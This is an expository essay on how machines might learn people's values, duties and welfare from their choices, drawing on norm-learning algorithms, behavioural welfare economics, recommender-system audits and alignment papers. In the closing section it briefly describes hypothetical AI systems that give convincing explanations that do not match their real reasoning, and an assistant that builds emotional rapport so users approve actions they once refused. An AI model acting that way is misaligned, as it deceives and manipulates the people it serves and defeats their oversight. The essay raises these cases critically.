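The duty to keep promises isn't unique to Vera, so a learner can also study other people. Suppose ten people have each promised to do one of two things, and each is equally likely to prefer either. If they acted only on their preferences, the chance that all ten would keep their promises would be 1 in 1,024.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built learners that use this kind of evidence. Each learner assumes that most people follow the same norms while pursuing their own interests. It starts with a list of possible norms and a low probability for each. After each action, it calculates how likely the action would be if a given norm were in force and updates that norm's probability.

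Suppose a learner initially assigns a 10 per cent probability to the norm that people must keep their promises. It assigns someone with Vera's tastes a 5 per cent probability of keeping her promise without the norm and a 95 per cent probability with it. One kept promise raises the probability of the norm to about 68 per cent, and a second raises it to 98 per cent. If a third person then breaks her promise, the probability falls back to 68 per cent, whereas the same violation would have eliminated the norm under Scobee and Sastry's method.

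Some of the norms are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another player's land. Others are obligations, each with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. In the simulation, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must clean it within 20 steps. Vera's promise has the same form, since making it obliges her to visit Will by the end of Wednesday.

The learner watched three experienced players who followed five norms, and had to identify those norms from 68 candidates. It learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. But it never became confident that farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to hand the apples over and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

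The learner also accepted many norms that nobody was following. By the end, it had found 83 per cent of the real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. That share had been 47 per cent a quarter of the way through, so watching for longer made the problem worse. For instance, the learner inferred a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted, because the cleaners had never let pollution get that high.

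Another experiment replaced old players with new ones who had to learn the norms from scratch. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when players lived for only 50 steps. Obligations sometimes died out even when players lived for 600 steps, partly because fewer players demonstrated them. When three learners started with no norms at all, they came to agree on some, but many of these served no purpose.

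A learner of this kind is better suited to promises than to private convictions. If George is the only person in his town who thinks he owes the poor half his income, the learner's observations of his neighbours will suggest that he has no such duty.

### Is a rule only a very large penalty?

If no concert could ever be worth more than 100 to Vera, a penalty of 100 for breaking a promise would make her keep every one, just as the rule does. A sceptic could add that the methods above already treat rules as penalties. Scobee and Sastry give forbidden actions a probability of zero, as an infinite penalty would. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract a cost from a player's reward when it breaks a norm, and the cost counts for more the more strongly the player believes that the norm is in force. Anwar and colleagues train their agent to maximise, in simplified form,

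reward − λ × (expected violations − α),

where α is the amount of violation they allow, which they set close to zero, and λ is a penalty.

However, Anwar and colleagues raise λ until the agent stays within the limit, rather than fixing it in advance. The penalty must be more than 3 to keep Vera from a concert worth 5, and more than 7 to keep her from one worth 9. A penalty that imitates the rule therefore has to rise with the temptation. If a learner watches Vera only on ordinary Wednesdays and settles on a penalty of 4, that penalty will not keep her from the concert worth 9. Her behaviour on those Wednesdays sets no upper limit on the penalty, so the designers have to choose one.

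They might set the penalty for a broken promise at a million units to be safe, but this would make the machine far too cautious. Suppose the bus to the hospital breaks down one time in 1,000 and a taxi one time in 2,000. Taking the taxi lowers the chance of a broken promise by 1 in 2,000, which is worth 500 units, or a hundred concerts. The machine would also avoid making promises, since any promise might be broken. A rule against choosing the concert has neither effect, because Vera does not choose a breakdown.

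Penalties work better than absolute rules when duties conflict. If Vera has promised the same evening to Will and to her mother, an absolute rule for each promise would leave her no permissible option. If breaking each promise carries a penalty instead, she can break the one with the smaller penalty.

A fixed penalty also can't fit some patterns of choice. Suppose Vera keeps her promise even when the concert is worth 9. She would break it to drive a neighbour to the doctor, because Will would accept that excuse. But on a free evening she would go to the concert and let the neighbour take a taxi. For her to keep the promise, the penalty must be more than 7. For her to break it for the neighbour, the drive must be worth at least 2 more than the penalty, and so more than 9. With those values she would choose the drive over the concert on a free evening, but she chooses the concert.

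A rule that excludes enjoyment as a reason for breaking a promise, but allows certain excuses, fits all three choices. This is close to Raz's view that norms let people act without weighing every reason. Similarly, when an obligation begins, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's players stop counting the apples they could eat and plan only to fulfil it, though they still weigh the effort involved and any prohibitions they would break.

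An economist could keep the penalty by letting its size depend on the excuse, much as he could redescribe Julia's apple. Both he and a learner that used the rule would then need to know which excuses count.

### Remembering the promise

In most IRL, the reward depends only on the current state and action. But Vera can face the same choice between a concert and a visit on two Wednesdays, when the only difference is whether she promised Will on Monday that she would visit. If the learner's description of the state leaves this out, and she has promised to visit on half the Wednesdays, it will observe her visiting on half of them and going to the concert on the rest. Under the noisy-choice model, it will infer that she values the two equally.

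Anwar and colleagues' constraints also don't depend on the past, and Scobee and Sastry left constraints that do for later work. *ILCL* (2025) is a more recent attempt to learn logical constraints that extend over time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan define norms over a player's whole history, and each player keeps a queue of obligations to fulfil.

For Vera, the simplest solution is to add "promised" or "not promised" to the state. The state may also need to include whom she promised, what she promised to do, by when, and whether that person has released her. Recording only whether she owes a visit to each of ten friends gives 1,024 combinations. If the designers include everything that has ever happened to her, no state will occur twice, and some reward function will fit whatever she does, as in Rohin Shah's example of the twitching robot. So they have to choose which facts to include, such as a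 promise, and which to leave out, such as the colour of Will's pyjamas.

The machine must also recognise when Vera makes a promise. "I'll try to come on Wednesday" may or may not count as one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that language models could be used to judge whether behaviour complies with a norm stated in ordinary words, or to translate such norms into formal rules.

### What the designers have to supply

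| Method | What the designers supply | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted values | A list of values, and comparisons that show what each one means | How much weight each person gives to each value |
| Constraints | The reward function, and behaviour that never breaks the constraints | What people rule out |
| Shared norms | What people otherwise want, and a list of possible norms | Which norms are in force |

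Even with all this, the learner may find out what Vera's duty is without finding out why she fulfils it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan separate the two questions, and note that designers can often give a machine the goal of complying. Knowing the duty may be enough to plan an ordinary Wednesday. But suppose Will loses his memory and will never know whether Vera came. If she keeps promises only to avoid embarrassment, she would now want the machine to book the concert, but if she thinks she owes him the visit, she would still want to go.

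## What evidence besides choice can tell values from mistakes?

Vera could simply tell the machine why she visits Will. Economists have traditionally given such answers less weight than choices, but choices can be just as hard to interpret. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students put a price on a coffee mug. Some students chose between the mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Others were given the mug and could sell it back, and their median valuation was $7.12, although both groups would end up with either a mug or money. An economist who wants to know what the mug is worth to the students needs a reason to trust one price over the other.

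### Setting some choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge people's welfare by their choices even when those choices conflict. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of a decision that may affect what a person chooses but that the economist treats as irrelevant to that person's welfare. Examples include which option is the default, how the options are presented, and when the person decides.

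Bernheim and Rangel suggest drawing this line by imagining that someone else chooses for Xenia. If she would pick a red car over a green one, a friend buying her a car can use that choice as a guide, because the colour is the same whoever chooses. But if an economist describes the option as "the red car, chosen by Xenia on Monday", the friend can't give it to her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere. They warn that if the description includes every feature of the decision, each option will appear on only one menu, as in the most detailed description of Julia's apples.

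On their criterion, x is better for a person than y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. Suppose Xenia would choose any sum above $3 over a mug but, if she already owned the mug, would sell it only for more than $7. Then $8 is better for her than the mug, and the mug is better than $2. She would choose $5 over the mug but would not sell the mug for $5, so the economist leaves the two unranked.

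These rankings cannot form a cycle, because a person who faced all the options in the cycle at once could not choose any of them. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other criterion that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs of options.

Even so, the criterion can leave open which option is best. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. Taking nothing may be best for him, since he chose it with everything on offer. Or the strawberry jam may be best, and the number of flavours overwhelmed him. Bernheim and Rangel think his choices are consistent with either explanation.

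An economist can settle more cases by discarding choices that people made without understanding their options. Bernheim and Rangel would identify these using evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or just a test of what the person knew. Suppose a man chooses x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If he was reading in a dark room, the economist should go by the first choice. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right, but nobody would infer that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with the person's choices under better ones.

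Their method helps less if Clara would choose at six in the evening to be asleep by midnight, but at midnight chooses to watch another episode. She understands both options at both times. One could argue that she judges better at six, when she isn't tempted, or at midnight, when she can feel how much she wants the episode. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices can't settle this. Asking her at six which of the two choices to respect doesn't help, because her answer is one more choice made at six. An economist could look for a further choice about whether to trust her answer at six or at midnight, but that would raise the same question.

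Evidence about Clara's brain might help. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated drug use damages the system that predicts rewards, so it malfunctions when the user sees things he associates with the drug. They would ignore choices the user makes around such cues and rely on others, such as a decision to commit himself in advance. If the opening music of Clara's series affected her in the same way, an economist could ignore her choices at midnight, but if she is merely tempted, he would need another reason to ignore them.

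### A rational self inside the person

Many economists go further and try to work out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, Hausman's term. Their main example comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Sunstein and Thaler want the manager to arrange the food so that customers do better by their own judgement. They describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

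Infante and colleagues ask what such a person would do. Joe takes cream cake when it is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They imagine a version of Joe, called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on his attention, knowledge, intelligence or willpower. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do. He may still find that neither is better all things considered, since there may be no correct way to weigh pleasure against health. If so, he makes no error by taking whatever is at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference that the manager could discover.

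If a rational person had to rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner might have to settle on a ranking arbitrarily, and the manager would learn nothing about Joe from it. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that the economist tries to recover this agent's preferences by removing the shell's effects. They object that nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning should produce a complete ranking.

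The same problem arises when economists correct choices with a statistical model. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky treatments violate expected-utility theory. The doctor estimates how much the patient overweights some probabilities and how much he dislikes losses, then works out what the patient would have chosen without these distortions. But the survey questions state the probabilities, and someone who has just read that a risk is 1 per cent doesn't believe it is 5 per cent. The model describes the patient's choices accurately, but that doesn't show that he reasoned badly.

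An algorithm that treats Tess's hyperbolic discounting as a bias is open to the same objection. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor use the corrected figures if she needs consistent ones to make a decision, as long as she doesn't claim to have found out what the patient really wanted. They call this regularisation.

Infante and colleagues' objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel's method, which they call only "similar to" purification. Bernheim and Rangel do not assume that Joe has a hidden ranking, and if his remaining choices conflict, they leave the cake and the fruit unranked. They also define a mistake as a misunderstanding of the options, which an observer can often check. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that a household has probably made a mistake if it buys electricity from one supplier when another sells exactly the same product for less.

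They contrast this with an experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers picked more unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. The workers knew what an apple and a Mars bar were, so they had no misunderstanding to correct.

Defenders of purification deny that it requires an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs only structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and not procedural rationality, which concerns how she reasons. This removes the need for an inner reasoner, but Joe's attitudes could fit together in more than one way, so the manager may still have to choose one.

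### A feed that users would not choose

Recommendation systems often infer what people want from much weaker evidence than a purchase. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that many researchers model recommendation as finding the items a user is most likely to engage with, because they assume she finds these the most rewarding.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In a preregistered audit, they compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with a baseline that showed the newest tweets first. The algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political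 tweets the algorithm selected for them.

One explanation needs no theory of mistakes. Suppose Zoe replies angrily whenever a stranger insults her party. Once she sees the insult, she can reply or scroll past, and she prefers to reply. Her reply doesn't show that she prefers seeing the insult to not seeing it, because she wasn't given that choice. The householders who gave at the door but would have preferred no visit were in the same position. To learn which feed Zoe prefers, the company could let her choose between one with such insults and one without.

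Zoe might choose the angry feed at midnight and the calmer one at breakfast. Bernheim and Rangel would then have no grounds for deleting either choice unless she had misunderstood it. If she told the company she wanted the calmer feed, that would be evidence, but she might be describing the person she would like to be.

Milli and colleagues also explored what would happen if the algorithm ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced the views users already held. If Zoe says she doesn't want a tweet, she may be rejecting a lie about her opponents or an accurate criticism of her own side. The company can't tell which from her rating, and only the first is clearly a reason to hide the tweet. Milli and colleagues recommend balancing engagement against stated preferences.

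### Why keep choices as evidence?

People usually give up less by saying something than by doing it. A man can falsely tell his friends that he loves opera without spending anything, but buying tickets to keep up the pretence costs him £60 each time. Choices are therefore good evidence when the person has to give up something she cares about. This is a reason to trust Xenia's decision to sell a mug for real money, but it gives little reason to trust Zoe's replies, which take her a few seconds. People can also choose strategically. If Zoe knows that the algorithm learns from her clicks, she can click on gardening videos in the hope of seeing fewer insults.

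Relying on choices also limits what an expert can impose. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends defining welfare by choice because economists then don't have to make possibly unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. On Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, an expert can't conclude that a person would have been better off with another option unless there are grounds for deleting her choice. Even after the deletions, every judgement about her welfare has to respect some of her choices. An economist who measured welfare by an index of happiness would not have to respect any of them.

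This protection weakens as the economist deletes more choices. If someone has severe dementia, all her choices may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of people who resemble her but can still process information. That is a sensible way to plan her care, but it depends on which resemblances count. The same reasoning would be much harder to accept if a company used it to override the choices of millions of healthy adults.

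Asking people directly also has problems. Infante and colleagues point out that judgements, like choices, depend on context. When people say how satisfied they are with their lives, they give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. Their stated reasons can also be vague.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied 1,500 open-ended survey answers in which people from 75 countries wrote instructions that an AI model would always try to follow. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But people meant different things by truthfulness, so a developer who only counted the requests might overestimate how much people agreed. Some wanted sources for every claim, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views.

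The answers averaged only 40 words, and the typical respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale therefore treat the answers as what came to mind first. The answers were also hard to interpret, and two people who coded the same sample for values agreed only moderately. Still, people often distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two outputs would miss. For example, a labeller who marks a blunt answer as better can't add that she would want bluntness only if she had asked for it.

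### Norms for a system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences, however well they measure them. They argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and that these preferences change and depend on context. When someone can't compare two values, a reward function imposes a comparison she has never made. They would therefore restrict reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. Elsewhere, they think a system should follow norms suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake in that role should help to agree on them.

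Suppose a client wants a tax assistant to hide some of his income, and would choose this every year. Satisfying his preferences means hiding the income, but a standard that other taxpayers could also accept would require the assistant to reduce the client's tax bill only by legal means. Correcting the client's errors would not give the same result, because he may understand the options perfectly and really want to cheat.

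Within the role, the assistant still needs to know what the client wants. He may prefer to pay in instalments, or to claim fewer deductions to reduce paperwork, and the simplest evidence is what he picks. Norms can also be paternalistic. People may agree that a good assistant should help Clara achieve her considered aims, but they would still have to decide whether it should switch off her television when she asks for another episode. Algorithms that learn norms from behaviour could show how assistants usually act, but not whether they should act that way. The people who negotiate a norm may also argue strategically. A company that sells advertising, for example, has a reason to say that a good assistant recommends products.

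Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a review and research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one thesis. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues looked for the same assumptions in other researchers' work. They started with four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept 94 that treated values as a central concern. Most of the 94 did not define values, and they relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. Smart and colleagues added the question of whether a paper defined values only after noticing how few did.

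They trace this habit to revealed preference theory, and complain that AI researchers adopted its premise, that behaviour shows what people value, without considering alternatives. The pattern may look stronger than it is in the starting papers, since three of the four are about training on human preferences or feedback. A missing definition also doesn't prove that a method fails. Researchers can usefully predict which of two answers people will choose without knowing why, as long as they don't describe the prediction as a discovery about values.

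Smart and colleagues also worry that developers increasingly use language models in place of human judges, which could leave people fewer ways to contest the values in a system. A person who picks the worse of two answers at least registers a disagreement, and a developer who asks only a model never sees it.

### Values with reasons attached

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for recording more information about people's values than a preference ranking does. It points out that someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family, and a ranking cannot record the difference. The paper proposes "thick" models of value, which would record how values support one another. For instance, a model could record that a woman values honesty because it makes trust possible, or looks after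 her health to be there for her children.

A thick model would also separate values from signals such as addictions, passing fads and social pressure. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which restricts what counts as a sentence but leaves people free to say what they like. If a user asks for help with his health, an assistant might learn that he means vitality and joy, and stop suggesting ways to live as long as possible. Edelman and colleagues think plain written principles are not enough, because a system has to interpret them. For example, a moderator that follows a rule against slurs may ban people from a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

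Edelman and colleagues also criticise repairs like Bernheim and Rangel's for relying on judgements from outside the theory of preference, such as which conditions make a choice suspect. This is true, and Bernheim and Rangel say that some of these judgements would be provisional. But a thick model also relies on outside judgements. Someone has to decide that a teenager's devotion to a band is a fad and his grandmother's devotion to her church is a value. Edelman and colleagues appeal to what most people would recognise as legitimate, which would not protect someone whose values are unusual. Bernheim and Rangel's economist could at least count the teenager's choices as evidence of his preferences, unless he had misunderstood what he was choosing.

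Edelman and colleagues point to early examples but describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. So it may be some time before anyone can test whether thick models make fewer such errors in practice.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, concentrates on one kind of connection between values, that of means to ends. His starting point is that people care about many things they never get to choose. He is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never met the man. He infers this from more basic values that almost everyone has, such as staying healthy. He calls the task of extending a person's known values to new cases the value generalisation problem.

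De Font-Reaulx's main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. An algorithm might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid flu. He would instead calculate the value of an outcome as its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things she cares about. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she thinks the vaccine will cut her risk from 30 to 10 per cent. Her expected loss from flu falls from 30 to 10, so the vaccine is worth 20. If the injection itself is worth −2 to her, the total is 18. If she then learns that she is already immune, the total falls to −2, and the algorithm can predict that she will refuse the vaccine.

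This kind of model can help to locate a mistake. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking because he falsely believes that it has almost no effect on his health, and who would not smoke without that belief. An observer who knows this can identify the belief as the mistake, but to find it out, the observer would need to ask him or test what he knows. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help him to smoke.

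The method is less useful for duty. Vera can explain her visit to Will by saying that she promised, but the visit isn't a means of having promised. The model could assign a value to keeping promises for its own sake, as in the bonus described earlier, but it would then have the same trouble with a machine that makes promises in order to keep them. The inferred chain of means and ends can also be wrong. Miriam may have got the vaccine because her employer required it, and an algorithm that inferred a fear of flu would then misjudge her view of face masks.

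### From what people choose to what they ought to choose

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no record of what people choose can establish what they ought to choose. A labeller who prefers answer A to answer B may be expressing a deep commitment or a whim, conforming to what others think, misunderstanding the answers, or trying to influence the model's later behaviour. Spizzirri holds that more behavioural data, including stated preferences, cannot resolve this ambiguity.

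His argument combines two problems. The first, whether the labeller misunderstood the answers, is a question of fact. Her employer can ask her to summarise them, just as an economist can find out whether a man was reading in the dark. Changing the conditions can also reveal a motive, as when people in the dictator game left with $9 because they didn't want the receiver to know about the game. The second problem is whether the model should share her values. Even if the employer learns that she acted on a deep commitment, he can't settle this from facts about her without a normative assumption, whether those facts come from her choices, her explanations or a scan of her brain.

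The April 2026 version of Spizzirri's paper claims only that a fixed specification of values is not enough for systems that become more capable and act in new situations. He gives the example of a model that learns to be transparent by explaining itself clearly. If it later becomes good at producing clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, clarity no longer separates honest explanations from convincing ones. He therefore wants people to keep revising specifications as they see what a system does, rather than stop specifying values.

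Revision would help in that case if someone noticed the problem, but it could make matters worse if the developers relied only on users' behaviour. In another of Spizzirri's examples, an assistant builds emotional rapport with its users, who then approve actions they would once have refused. Developers who updated a specification from those approvals would be treating the change as a new preference. To find out whether the users had changed their minds for good reasons, the developers could tell them how the assistant had gained their trust and then ask them again.
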